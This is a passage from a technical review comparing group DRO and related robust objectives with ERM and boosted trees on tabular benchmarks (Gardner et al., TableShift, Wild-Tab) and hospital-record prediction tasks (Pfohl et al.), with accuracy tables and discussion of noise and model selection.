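The two ACS datasets come from the American Community Survey, BRFSS is a US telephone health survey, and LARC contains student records from the University of Michigan. Training and test data come from the same population, so the only shift comes from scoring each group separately. This is an extreme change in group proportions, which group DRO's guarantee covers.

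The 17 methods are seven robust objectives, three fairness methods, four kinds of tree ensemble and three ordinary baselines. Gardner and colleagues tried 405 settings of a plain neural network, including different strengths of weight decay. For group DRO, they combined each of these with four step sizes for the group weights, for a total of 1,620 configurations. Chi-square DRO had 2,835 configurations, and XGBoost, a popular tree method, had 1,944. This tuning gave group DRO a better chance to perform well than it had in WILDS, where it mostly reused ERM's hyperparameters.

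### Why DRO losses come with neural networks

A decision tree sorts rows by yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person is over 40, and makes one prediction for each final branch. Gradient boosting adds small trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. XGBoost and LightGBM are two fast implementations. *OT-FairBoost* (2026) describes boosted trees as competitive on tabular data and notes that few fairness methods change how these trees are trained.

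Group DRO updates parameters in small gradient steps, which do not work for decision trees. Moving an age split from 40.2 to 40.3 years usually changes no prediction, so the gradient is zero. Gardner and colleagues therefore applied all the robust objectives to neural networks, as most earlier studies had done.

A different training procedure can get around this problem, because boosting needs only the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's current predictions. Pereira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2025), in *M²FGB*, use this to train boosted trees on a mixture of the average loss and the worst group's loss:

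$$(1-\lambda)\,L+\lambda\max_g L_g.$$

Each round of boosting has four steps:

1. Compute the current loss of every group.
2. Shift weight toward the groups with the highest losses, keeping the total weight at $\lambda$.
3. Compute how the weighted loss would change with each row's prediction.
4. Fit a new tree to those gradients and add it to the model.

### Worst-group accuracy

The table shows the highest worst-group accuracy that each method reached with any configuration.

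| Dataset | Logistic regression | Plain network | Group DRO | Chi-square DRO | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 78.5 | 79.1 | 78.3 | 64.1 | 79.6 |
| ACS Public Coverage | 71.8 | 73.8 | 71.8 | 68.3 | 74.4 |
| BRFSS | 84.9 | 85.4 | 85.5 | 86.3 | 86.8 |
| LARC | 72.0 | 72.1 | 70.2 | 61.0 | 73.6 |
| Adult | 80.8 | 81.4 | 80.7 | 70.7 | 83.6 |
| COMPAS | 64.4 | 71.5 | 68.2 | 67.6 | 71.1 |
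| Communities and Crime | 75.4 | 78.7 | 81.6 | 78.9 | 83.6 |
| German Credit | 72.7 | 75.0 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 81.8 |

XGBoost scores higher than both DRO methods on all eight datasets. On three of the four largest (ACS Income, ACS Public Coverage and LARC), the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. On the fourth, BRFSS, the 14 methods tested all have overall accuracies between 89.5% and 90.1%, probably because most respondents do not have diabetes and a model predicts the disease only when it estimates a probability above one half.

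On ACS Income, ACS Public Coverage, LARC and Adult, XGBoost with default settings beat the best of the 1,620 group DRO configurations. On German Credit, the default settings gave 55.0%, compared with 81.8% for the best configuration. That test set has 100 people in four groups, so much of the difference may be due to chance in selecting the best of 1,944 models.

Gardner and colleagues name two exceptions where another method had higher worst-group accuracy than the tree ensembles: CVaR DRO with DORO on Adult, and fairness-constrained boosted trees on Communities and Crime. Neither difference is statistically significant, and each method's overall accuracy was below its best when its worst-group accuracy was highest. However, their table of best scores shows two different exceptions. The fairness-constrained trees lead on Adult, with 84.5% compared with 83.7% for LightGBM. On COMPAS, a neural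 network with a penalty on the variance of its losses reaches 72.9%, compared with 71.8% for LightGBM. The COMPAS test set has about 720 people, so a one-point difference in its worst group is well within noise.

### How much of the difference is due to the trees

Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that their main comparison is hard to interpret because XGBoost and group DRO differ in both model type and training objective. Their plain network helps because it is the same type of model as the one trained with group DRO.

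| Dataset | XGBoost minus group DRO | XGBoost minus plain network | Plain network minus group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| ACS Public Coverage | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| LARC | 3.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| BRFSS | 1.3 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Adult | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

On the three datasets where XGBoost is significantly better than group DRO, more than half of the gap comes from group DRO doing worse than a plain network. A lack of tuning does not explain this, since group DRO had four times as many configurations. Even logistic regression, with eight settings, matched or beat group DRO on ACS Income, ACS Public Coverage, LARC and Adult.

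Group DRO beat the plain network by 2.9 points on Communities and Crime and by 3.9 on German Credit, the two smallest datasets. These gains are weak evidence because, in a group of 25 people, a single prediction changes the accuracy by four points.

Pereira and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, keeping the trees and changing the objective. They compared their worst-group version of boosting with ordinary LightGBM on German Credit, COMPAS, ENEM (results from a Brazilian school exam) and a version of ACS Income with 1.66 million people and eight groups. The two methods performed about the same when tuned for a mixture of overall and worst-group accuracy. Tuning also overfitted the validation data, because worst-group accuracy there depends on few people.

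The worst-group term made a large difference when the goal was a high true positive rate, the share of actual positives that the model classifies as positive. On the ENEM training data, the rate in the worst group rose to nearly 75%, while under LightGBM it never exceeded 50%. A model can raise this rate just by predicting "positive" more often. Standard training does not optimize for a high true positive rate, but it tends to produce high accuracy in all groups. Across Gardner and colleagues' configurations, the median correlation between overall and worst-group accuracy was 0.87. On Waterbirds, by contrast, a model can have high average accuracy and still fail on the smallest group.

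### CVaR, chi-square DRO and DORO

DRO without group labels performs much worse. On ACS Income, the best overall accuracy under chi-square DRO was 69.4%, compared with 82.1% for the plain network, so it did not simply trade accuracy in one group for accuracy in another. CVaR DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of only 58.2% on ACS Income and 49.2% on LARC.

DORO, which ignores the highest losses before taking the worst case, raised CVaR's worst-group accuracy to 78.8% on ACS Income and from 71.2% to 81.0% on Adult. This fits Zhai and colleagues' explanation that objectives like CVaR fail when many examples are unpredictable. But Gardner and colleagues used different code for DORO and for the original objectives, which may account for some of the improvement. Even with DORO, CVaR only about matched the plain network, which scored 79.1% on ACS Income and 81.4% on Adult.

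Robust networks were also more sensitive to how the final model was chosen. Choosing by the lowest CVaR loss instead of the highest accuracy significantly reduced worst-group accuracy for chi-square DRO and group DRO, but made little difference for XGBoost. The chi-square DRO search on ACS Income also took far more computation, at 58 GPU-days compared with one day on a CPU for XGBoost.

### Five prediction tasks from hospital records

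In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared training methods on patient records. Nearly all their models are neural networks, so model type has little influence on the comparison.

Three of the five tasks use 212,140 patients from STARR, a database of Stanford hospital records. The models predict at admission whether a patient will die in the hospital, stay for seven days or longer, or return within 30 days of discharge. The other two tasks are to predict death in the hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, using 21,139 patients from the MIMIC-III database and 30,680 from eICU. Pfohl and colleagues divided the patients by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity, one attribute at a time. They compared these approaches:

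- Pooled ERM trains one network on all patients and selects it by average validation loss.
- Separate models train on one group each.
- Balanced sampling draws equally from every group.
- Worst-case selection trains with ERM but picks the stopping point and hyperparameters by the worst group's validation score.
- Group DRO comes in five versions. One is the standard method. Two adjust each group's loss for its size, in opposite directions. Another subtracts the part of the loss that reflects how common the outcome is in the group. The last sets the group weights by AUC instead of loss.

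AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The study also measures average loss and calibration error, which is the average difference between predicted risks and observed frequencies.

In predicting deaths in the STARR data, pooled ERM had an AUC of 0.827 (95% interval 0.81 to 0.83), a loss of 0.090 (0.088 to 0.091) and a calibration error of 0.0027 (0.0012 to 0.0035). Its AUC was 0.85 for women and 0.78 for men, was between 0.80 and 0.84 for the five race and ethnicity groups, and varied most by age.

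| Age | Patients | Died in the hospital | AUC under pooled ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 24,638 | 0.7% | 0.73 (0.64–0.80) |
| 30–44 | 47,177 | 0.6% | 0.89 (0.86–0.92) |
| 45–54 | 28,847 | 1.8% | 0.82 (0.78–0.85) |
| 55–64 | 37,717 | 2.5% | 0.82 (0.80–0.84) |
| 65–74 | 38,555 | 2.9% | 0.79 (0.76–0.81) |
| 75–90 | 35,206 | 4.1% | 0.73 (0.70–0.75) |

### The few improvements over pooled ERM

These are the main improvements for individual groups in predicting deaths in the STARR data:

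| Method | Group | Measure | Change from pooled ERM (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sampling | Black patients | Calibration error | −0.0035 (−0.0089 to −0.0005) |
| Separate models | Ages 18–29 | Calibration error | −0.0030 (−0.0052 to −0.0006) |
| Separate models | Ages 30–44 | Calibration error | −0.0027 (−0.0044 to −0.0016) |
| Selection by worst-group AUC | "Other" race or ethnicity | AUC | +0.013 (0.003 to 0.027) |
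| Selection by worst-group AUC | Women | AUC | +0.007 (0.0002 to 0.015) |
| Group DRO | Ages 75–90 | Calibration error | −0.0037 (−0.0057 to −0.0005) |

Group DRO's only improvement was in calibration for the oldest patients, 4.1% of whom died. It reduced the average error in their predicted risks from 0.68 percentage points to about 0.3. Selecting models by worst-group AUC raised overall AUC by about 0.007, but it also increased overall calibration error and did not raise AUC in the worst group.

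With 13 groups and three measures, each method is compared with pooled ERM 39 times. If a method were no better, about one of its 95% intervals would still show an improvement by chance. The number of improvements in the table is not much higher than that.

Group DRO over age groups made performance somewhat worse, raising loss and calibration error and lowering AUC, especially for younger patients. These effects were largest when the method weighted groups by AUC and smallest when it corrected for each group's death rate.

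Results on the other tasks were similar. For long stays, separate models and some versions of group DRO improved overall calibration but not loss. No method beat pooled ERM for readmissions, and in intensive care pooled ERM was best overall and for every group. Pfohl and colleagues found that the other ERM variants usually did better than group DRO.

Their tuning may have put group DRO at a disadvantage. They reused the learning rate, network size and dropout chosen for pooled ERM, and searched only over settings such as the step size and stopping rule. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, group DRO often needed much stronger regularization than the default. However, Gardner and colleagues tuned all of the network's settings for group DRO, and it still did no better than a plain network on their large datasets.

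### Noise as a limit on the worst group

Pfohl and colleagues suggest that improving results for a particular group may require more patients from that group, or new information that makes the outcome easier to predict. On this view, the worst group's errors come largely from noise and small samples, which a different training objective cannot remove.

In the STARR data, group DRO can give an age group more weight because its outcomes are noisier. A model that simply predicted each age group's death rate would have a logarithmic loss of about 0.17 for patients aged 75 to 90 and 0.04 for those aged 30 to 44. The loss is higher for the oldest patients mainly because more of them die. Patients aged 18 to 29 have an AUC as low as that of the oldest patients, but they get little weight because few of them die and their loss is therefore small. This may explain why group DRO over age did most harm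 to younger patients, and why the version that corrected for death rates did the least.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) gives a theoretical example with one noiseless distribution and one in which the outcome is a coin flip. DRO focuses on the coin flips, although no model can predict them. As a result, its loss on one of the distributions is 0.21 higher than the lowest possible loss on that distribution. Minimizing the largest such gap instead reduces it to 0.03.

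This remedy depends on good estimates of the lowest achievable loss, which are hardest to get for small groups. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, subtracting a margin for uncertainty lowered the estimate for a Swiss hospital with 123 patients from 0.237 to 0.027. Ordinary group DRO can still help when achievable losses are similar across groups. On a US health survey of 17,005 adults, grouped by how much of the assessment they completed, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 66.5%, compared with 65.0% for ERM on the same features.

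### When reweighting can change the predictions

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, one can work out exactly when group weights matter. Let $q_g$ be the weight of group $g$, $p_g(x)$ the frequency of features $x$ in that group, and $r_g(x)$ the true risk for its members with those features. The prediction that minimizes the weighted logarithmic loss is

$$f(x)=\frac{\sum_g q_g\,p_g(x)\,r_g(x)}{\sum_g q_g\,p_g(x)}.$$

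If people with the same features have the same risk in every group, the weights cancel, and ERM and group DRO make the same predictions as long as every group keeps some weight. The weights also cancel if the features reveal the group, because then only one group contributes to the sum for any $x$. Pfohl and colleagues' STARR models had age, sex, race and ethnicity among their inputs, so they could already learn a different relation for each group. Models trained separately on each group mostly did not do clearly better, which suggests that pooling the groups had not prevented this, although each separate model also had less data.

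Reweighting also makes the average loss noisier in finite data. Balancing the five race and ethnicity groups in STARR gives each Black patient about 14 times the weight of each White patient. If losses vary equally within every group, the weighted average loss is as noisy as an unweighted average over about 108,000 patients, roughly half the actual number.

Waterbirds is an exception to this argument. A gull is a waterbird on any background, so the ideal predictor is the same for every group. Group DRO still helped, because networks trained with ERM relied too much on the background. Reweighting can therefore help when a model learns from large groups a shortcut that is wrong for small ones, even if the ideal predictor is the same for all groups. The hospital results show little sign of such a shortcut, since balanced sampling should have weakened one but generally did not improve performance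 beyond a few gains in calibration.

Small samples also mean that the hospital study could miss real gains of a few points in some groups. The STARR data contain about 163 deaths among Black patients. About 41 of those deaths would be in the test set, and the interval for this group's AUC runs from 0.77 to 0.87. The youngest age group in MIMIC-III is smaller still, with 873 patients and a death rate of 5.6% by Pfohl and colleagues' counts, or about 12 deaths in the test set. Pfohl and colleagues add that robust training might help more with smaller datasets, simpler models or more extreme imbalance.

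### A gain when race was not an input

Do, Ranganath and colleagues (2026) report a more favorable result for group DRO in *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models*. They predicted survival after surgery for 418,968 prostate cancer patients, 78.5% of them White. To evaluate the model on each group, they paired patients from that group with patients from other groups and measured how often the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died sooner.

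| Group | Standard training | Penalty on risk differences | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.678 | 0.692 | 0.696 |
| Hispanic | 0.689 | 0.693 | 0.697 |
| Asian | 0.696 | 0.702 | 0.707 |

The figure for White patients started at 0.699 and fell only slightly. The middle column shows results for a simpler method that penalizes differences between groups in average predicted risk. This method achieved most of the gain for Black patients.

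Do and colleagues left race out of the inputs, so patients with the same recorded features could have different risks depending on their race, in which case the weights do not cancel. Their measure is also sensitive to errors that affect a whole group. If a model underestimates the risk of all Black patients, it will misrank many pairs of Black and non-Black patients, even if it ranks Black patients correctly among themselves. The study also describes only one network design, with fixed training settings, so better tuning might have improved the baseline. Testing a standard model with race as an input would show how much of the gain depends on leaving race out.

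## TableShift: fifteen tabular tasks tested on new domains

The 2022 comparisons on tabular data and patient records drew training and test data from the same population and scored each group separately. People also apply models to groups missing from the training data, such as patients with a different kind of insurance. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) introduced a benchmark for this problem and compared 19 methods on it, four of them based on DRO. None of the four reliably raised accuracy on the new domains. The paper also reports that robust methods narrowed the shift gap, but most of that narrowing disappears when every method is averaged over the same tasks.

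### The tasks

Each of the 15 tasks is to predict a yes-or-no outcome from tabular data such as survey answers or medical records. The datasets range from 8,280 to 5.9 million rows. In the table below, "positive" means the outcome is yes. The last column gives the shift gap, in percentage points, for the better of two tuned tree methods, XGBoost and LightGBM.

| Task | Test domain | Several training domains | Positive, ID (%) | Positive, OOD (%) | Gap |
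|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments: student's next answer is correct | 10 new schools | Yes | 69.5 | 43.7 | −34.5 |
| HELOC: outcome of a home equity credit line | Applicants on the other side of a credit-risk cutoff | No | 25.5 | 56.9 | −22.6 |
| Public health insurance | People with disabilities | No | 22.4 | 63.6 | −14.5 |
| College Scorecard: low completion rate | Six other types of institution | Yes | 12.7 | 31.1 | −11.2 |
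| Death in hospital after intensive care | Medicare and Medicaid patients | Yes | 8.5 | 12.4 | −6.3 |
| Sepsis within six hours | Patients over 47 hours into their stay | No | 1.2 | 7.5 | −6.1 |
| Hospital readmission | Patients admitted through the emergency room | Yes | 41.6 | 49.4 | −5.9 |
| Childhood lead exposure | Children from poor households | No | 2.9 | 8.0 | −5.1 |
| Diabetes | Everyone except non-Hispanic White people | Yes | 12.7 | 17.4 | −4.5 |
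| Hypertension | Overweight and obese people | No | 40.2 | 58.4 | −4.4 |
| Intensive care stay over three days | Medicare patients | Yes | 39.8 | 45.6 | −3.4 |
| Voting in a US presidential election | Southern states | Yes | 80.4 | 75.4 | −2.6 |
| Food stamps | One region of the South | Yes | 19.1 | 22.0 | −2.4 |
| Unemployment | People without a high school education | Yes | 3.4 | 5.2 | −1.3 |
| Income above $56,000 | New England | Yes | 32.1 | 39.8 | −1.3 |

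Gardner and colleagues included a task only if tuned baselines had a statistically significant gap. Where several test domains were plausible, they held out each in turn and kept one that produced a large gap for the tree methods. For sepsis, holding out a hospital produced no gap, so they held out longer stays instead. The benchmark therefore contains more harmful shifts than a random sample of new domains would. Because only the tree methods' gaps guided the choice of domains, the choice also tends to enlarge those gaps relative to other methods' gaps.

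### Four methods based on DRO

All four DRO methods train the same kind of plain neural network, a multilayer perceptron, and differ only in the objective:

- CVaR and chi-square DRO count as one method. The search treats the choice between the two as one more setting to tune, so the reported result comes from whichever scored better on validation data.
- Group DRO over domains uses the training domains as its groups, such as regions or sources of hospital admissions.
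- Group DRO over labels has two groups, the positive and the negative examples.
- Adversarial label DRO also takes the worst case over the proportions of the two labels, but only within a chosen distance of a reference set of proportions.

None of these methods has a guarantee that covers the TableShift test data. Group DRO over domains is guaranteed to work only for mixtures of the training domains, but every test domain is new. Group DRO over labels has a guarantee for any change in the share of positive examples, but only if people with the same label have the same distribution of features in the training and test domains. This is unlikely in the insurance task, for example, because disabled people with public insurance probably differ from other people with public insurance in age, work and income.

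Group DRO over domains also needs at least two training domains. With only one, it is the same as ERM. In the insurance task, everyone in the training data belongs to one domain, people without disabilities. Five tasks have this limitation, which leaves ten. ASSISTments is one of the ten, but it has about 700 training schools and Gardner and colleagues found it impractical to run the method there, so there are results for nine. (Diabetes may not belong on the list either. The paper counts it among the ten but describes its training domain as White non-Hispanic people only. Group DRO and ERM have identical accuracy on it to three decimal places.)

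Gardner and colleagues gave every method 100 tuning trials per task. An adaptive search used the results of earlier trials to choose settings for later ones. For the DRO methods, the search covered the network's learning rate, weight decay, size, dropout and training length, as well as the DRO objective's settings. They then picked the trial with the highest accuracy on ID validation data. This was a fairer test of group DRO than the one in WILDS.

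### Accuracy on familiar and new domains

Each cell in the table gives ID accuracy, then OOD accuracy, in percent. "Plain network" is the same kind of network trained with ERM, and CatBoost is a third method for boosted trees.

| Task | Plain network | CVaR or chi-square DRO | Group DRO, domains | Group DRO, labels | Adversarial label DRO | XGBoost | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | 93.3 / 58.3 | 93.2 / 58.3 | – | 92.8 / 57.4 | – | 93.0 / 59.1 | 94.3 / 58.4 |
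| HELOC | 73.4 / 53.8 | 74.5 / 43.1 | – | 74.5 / 43.1 | 74.5 / 43.1 | 74.5 / 43.1 | 72.7 / 58.2 |
| Public insurance | 80.8 / 61.2 | 80.9 / 64.7 | – | 77.6 / 36.4 | – | 80.5 / 66.1 | 81.4 / 69.0 |
| College Scorecard | 94.7 / 84.5 | 95.0 / 86.2 | 94.4 / 82.9 | 92.8 / 81.7 | 93.7 / 82.6 | 94.2 / 83.0 | 95.7 / 88.5 |
| Readmission | 64.8 / 61.2 | 62.8 / 57.8 | 63.9 / 60.0 | 65.2 / 61.6 | 65.5 / 60.3 | 65.1 / 60.5 | 65.9 / 61.8 |
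| Hypertension | 66.4 / 58.3 | 59.8 / 41.6 | – | 66.5 / 60.4 | 66.6 / 60.1 | 67.1 / 58.8 | 67.0 / 59.9 |
| Intensive care stay | 59.9 / 54.4 | 60.1 / 54.4 | 60.2 / 54.4 | 59.0 / 54.2 | 60.2 / 54.4 | 71.0 / 66.9 | 71.0 / 67.4 |
| Food stamps | 84.1 / 81.5 | 84.4 / 81.9 | 84.0 / 81.7 | 77.1 / 75.2 | 84.3 / 81.2 | 84.4 / 82.0 | 84.9 / 82.5 |
| Unemployment | 97.3 / 96.0 | 97.3 / 96.1 | 97.1 / 95.8 | 94.7 / 92.6 | 97.2 / 96.0 | 97.3 / 96.1 | 97.3 / 96.2 |
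| Income | 82.8 / 81.3 | 82.8 / 81.8 | 82.7 / 81.3 | 81.9 / 81.8 | 82.9 / 81.9 | 82.1 / 79.2 | 83.2 / 81.4 |

Across its nine tasks, group DRO over domains never beat the plain network's accuracy on new domains by more than 0.2 points. It was 1.6 points worse on College Scorecard and 1.2 points worse on readmission. Results for CVaR or chi-square DRO varied more. It was 3.5 points better than the plain network on public insurance and 1.7 points better on College Scorecard, but 10.7 points worse on HELOC and 16.7 points worse on hypertension. Group DRO over labels gained 2.1 points on hypertension and lost 24.8 on public insurance.

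CatBoost had higher OOD accuracy than the plain network on all ten tasks in the table, and it beat every DRO method on eight of them. On the other two, hypertension and income, the best DRO method led by half a point. Among the table's tasks with several training domains, CatBoost's lead over the networks was largest on intensive care stays. That dataset has over 1,000 features, and the networks apparently learned almost nothing from them.

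Differences of about a point may be due to chance in tuning. When Gardner and colleagues repeated the whole tuning search with new random seeds, the plain network's OOD accuracy ranged from 84.5% to 85.9% on College Scorecard and from 58.3% to 59.8% on hypertension. They did not repeat the search for any DRO method. The gains and losses of one or two points on College Scorecard are therefore weak evidence for or against DRO.

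Across all tasks and methods, ID and OOD accuracy have a correlation of 0.81, and Gardner and colleagues conclude that improving ID accuracy is likely to improve OOD accuracy too. Part of this correlation exists only because some tasks are easier than others in both domains. Within a task, the relation can reverse. On HELOC, the methods with the highest ID accuracy in the table have the lowest OOD accuracy. But Nastl and Hardt (2024) also found that higher ID accuracy went with higher OOD accuracy when they varied the features instead of the objective. They tested whether models that use only causes of the outcome transfer better to new domains. Models that used all available features were more accurate in both domains on every task, and their accuracy fell no more under the shift than that of the causal models.

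### Why a smaller gap can mean a worse model

Gardner and colleagues' main conclusion about robust methods is that they reduced the shift gap by lowering ID accuracy, without raising OOD accuracy. As with group DRO on Py150 in WILDS, a model like that is worse despite its smaller gap. Suppose two invented models each make predictions for 1,000 patients from familiar hospitals and 1,000 from a new one:

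| | Correct, familiar hospitals | Correct, new hospital | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 | 800 | −10 points |
| Model B | 810 | 780 | −3 points |

Model B makes 90 more errors at the familiar hospitals and 20 more at the new one. If a share $s$ of future patients comes from the new hospital, A's accuracy is $90-10s$ percent and B's is $81-3s$ percent. A is more accurate for every $s$, by 9 points when all patients are from familiar hospitals and by 2 when all are from the new one. A small gap between hospitals doesn't show that a model is accurate, since a coin flip would have no gap.

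On the food stamp task, for example, group DRO over labels had a smaller gap than the plain network (−1.9 points versus −2.6), but its accuracy in the new region was 6.3 points lower than the plain network's.

However, the published averages greatly overstate how much robust methods narrowed the gap. ASSISTments, which has a gap of about 35 points, is included in the averages for the plain network and the trees but not in those for group DRO over domains, adversarial label DRO and the domain generalization methods, because Gardner and colleagues could not run those methods on it. The table compares the published gaps with gaps calculated from the individual results on the nine tasks that have results for all these methods.

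| Method | ID accuracy, nine tasks | OOD accuracy, nine tasks | Gap, nine tasks | Gap in the published averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 85.3 | 81.8 | −3.5 | −6.8 |
| XGBoost | 84.9 | 80.5 | −4.5 | −7.4 |
| Plain network | 83.5 | 79.5 | −4.0 | −7.1 |
| CVaR or chi-square DRO | 83.3 | 79.4 | −3.9 | −7.0 |
| Group DRO, domains | 83.2 | 79.1 | −4.1 | −4.1 |
| Group DRO, labels | 81.8 | 78.0 | −3.8 | −7.0 |
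| Adversarial label DRO | 83.4 | 79.2 | −4.2 | −4.2 |
| CORAL | 82.4 | 77.7 | −4.7 | −4.7 |
| IRM | 80.0 | 74.9 | −5.1 | −5.1 |

On the same nine tasks, group DRO over domains and the plain network have practically equal gaps between ID and OOD accuracy, although in the published averages group DRO appears to cut the gap from 7.1 points to 4.1. CORAL and IRM have larger gaps than the plain network on these tasks, but much smaller ones in the published averages. Among the DRO methods, only group DRO over labels narrowed the gap by more than a tenth of a point, because its ID accuracy fell by 1.7 points and its OOD accuracy by 1.6.

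No DRO method had a higher average OOD accuracy than the plain network, so the more important half of the conclusion still holds. CatBoost had the highest accuracy in both domains and the smallest gap in the table, so a smaller gap does not always require lower accuracy.

### How label shift produces a gap

The shift gap tended to be larger on tasks where the share of positive examples changed more. Gardner and colleagues measured this label shift as the squared difference between the ID and OOD shares, and its correlation with the size of the gap was about 0.7. Label shift and ID accuracy together explained 99% of the variance in OOD accuracy. These figures are based on hundreds of points but only 15 different label shifts, because all methods on a task share the same shift.

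Simple arithmetic explains why the two would be related. Let $a$ be the share of positive examples that a model classifies correctly and $b$ the share of negative examples. If a proportion $\pi$ of the examples is positive, accuracy is $\pi a+(1-\pi)b$. If $a$ and $b$ are the same in both domains, the gap is

$$(\pi_{\text{OOD}}-\pi_{\text{ID}})(a-b).$$

In the insurance task, the share of people with public insurance rises from 22.4% in the training domain to 63.6% among people with disabilities. A model that correctly classified 50% of people with public insurance and 90% of those without it would be 81% accurate in the training domain and 65% accurate among people with disabilities. The actual results for CVaR or chi-square DRO are close to this, at 80.9% and 64.7%. Label shift alone could therefore produce a gap of this size, although the real shift probably involves other changes too.

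The formula also predicts that a model with $a=b$ has no gap from label shift. Group DRO over labels should move a model toward $a=b$, since it gives extra weight to whichever class has the higher loss. But if positive examples are rare, treating the two classes equally usually lowers ordinary accuracy. On food stamps, a model that predicted "no" for everyone would score 80.9% ID and 78.0% OOD, better than group DRO over labels did.

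Several of the neural networks may have predicted the same label for every example. On intensive care stays, a model that always predicts a short stay would score 60.2% and 54.4%, the same as group DRO over domains. Every DRO method on HELOC, and both CVaR and chi-square DRO on hypertension, also have the same accuracies as a constant "no". Positive examples are so rare in lead exposure and sepsis that nearly all methods, including the trees, score the same as a constant "no". Accuracy on these tasks is therefore almost no help in judging which objective is better.

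Gardner and colleagues also measured changes in the inputs and changes in the relation between input and label, but neither was clearly related to the gap. Their measure of changes in the input-label relation compares a network's internal features in the two domains without using the test labels, so it cannot detect whether the correct label for the same person has changed. *TabMF* (2026) instead uses a pre-trained model to represent each dataset as a vector. Across nine TableShift tasks, the distance between the ID and OOD vectors had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the average drop in accuracy, although nine tasks are too few to establish how well this would work elsewhere.

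### Model selection, worst groups and stronger networks

Choosing models by ID accuracy can work against methods that give up some ID accuracy for robustness. On public insurance, group DRO over labels scores 77.6% ID and 36.4% OOD, the same as always predicting "no". That prediction is wrong for every positive example, although the method is meant to protect the worse class. Suppose another of the 100 trials had classified 75% of each class correctly. Its accuracy would have been about 75% in both domains, higher than CatBoost's OOD accuracy, but it would not have been selected because its ID accuracy was below 77.6%. The published results do not include the rejected trials, so it is unknown whether any were this good.

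This selection rule hurt standard methods too. On HELOC, the ID validation set has only 278 people, and XGBoost scored the same as a model that always predicts "no", 15 points below CatBoost on the new domain. Like WILDS, TableShift provides OOD validation data for every task, but Gardner and colleagues did not use it to select models. Their rule fits cases where no data from the new domain is available, but other rules could give different rankings.

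Group DRO over domains is designed to improve performance in the worst training domain, but TableShift reports only average accuracy over the training domains and average accuracy in the test domain. Group DRO could improve the worst training domain without raising either average, so the study does not show whether it did. The same researchers' 2022 study of known demographic groups did report worst-group accuracy, and there too group DRO did worse than boosted trees.

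The four DRO methods used only plain networks, while some of the methods they were compared with used architectures designed for tables. To test whether this mattered, Gardner and colleagues combined group DRO with three stronger networks: FT-Transformer, which applies a transformer to the columns of a table; NODE, which imitates decision trees; and ResNet, which has connections that skip layers. They tuned each network with ERM and with group DRO on five tasks. The table shows the change in OOD accuracy, in percentage points, from ERM to group DRO.

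| Network | College Scorecard | Food stamps | Hypertension | Voting | Lead exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | −4.4 | −2.1 | +0.4 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| NODE | −0.9 | 0.0 | −0.5 | +0.9 | 0.0 |
| ResNet | −3.0 | −0.2 | −1.8 | +1.1 | 0.0 |

Group DRO helped all three networks on voting, but each score there has a 95% interval of about ±1.3 points. Across the experiment, its largest drops in score are several times larger than any gain. The experiment is small, and it is not entirely clear how the groups were defined, because hypertension and lead exposure have only one training domain in the main study. Still, the results show no sign that a weak architecture was limiting group DRO's performance.

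Group DRO did not help even the plain network on the nine shared tasks, so those results do not support Gardner and colleagues' suggestion that it may mainly improve weak networks. They suggested this because group DRO appeared to help the plain network.

### Regression on ship and weather data

TableShift has only yes-or-no outcomes. *Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023) ran a similar comparison on three regression datasets, in which the outcome is a number. In two, the outcome is the power a cargo ship uses, with simulated data in one and real measurements in the other. In the third, it is air temperature. The test data come from a later period than the training data and, for the OOD score, also from unfamiliar wind speeds or climates.

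Kolesnikov tuned each of ten methods with a random search of 20 settings, repeated the search three times, and selected models on out-of-distribution validation data. The table shows the mean absolute error, so lower is better, with the published error estimates in parentheses.

| Dataset | ERM, ID | Group DRO, ID | ERM, OOD | Group DRO, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship power, simulated (kW) | 875 (12) | 875 (17) | 932 (16) | 934 (15) |
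| Ship power, real (kW) | 996 (35) | 993 (46) | 1,576 (133) | 1,784 (63) |
| Air temperature (°C) | 1.353 (0.024) | 1.356 (0.029) | 1.741 (0.008) | 1.734 (0.016) |

ERM and group DRO perform nearly equally on the simulated ship data and on temperature. On the real ship data, group DRO's OOD error is 13% higher than ERM's. This difference is about 2.4 times its standard error if the figures in parentheses are standard deviations over the three repetitions, and 1.4 times if they are standard errors. Neither ratio would be strong evidence that group DRO is worse, but these results provide no evidence that it is better.

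These results also suggest that selecting on ID data is not the only reason for group DRO's poor results on TableShift, since Kolesnikov selected on shifted data. But the shifted validation data were a poor guide to the test data. On the real ship data, ERM's validation error was lower OOD (628 kW) than ID (1,002 kW), although the OOD conditions were supposed to be harder. Its test error was higher OOD (1,576 kW) than ID (996 kW). Group DRO's error was 7 kW above ERM's in validation and 208 kW above it in testing.

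### Tabular foundation models on the same shifts

Since TableShift appeared, researchers have developed tabular foundation models, which are pre-trained on a very large number of tables. These models take the labelled training rows as context and predict the labels of new rows, usually without updating their parameters.

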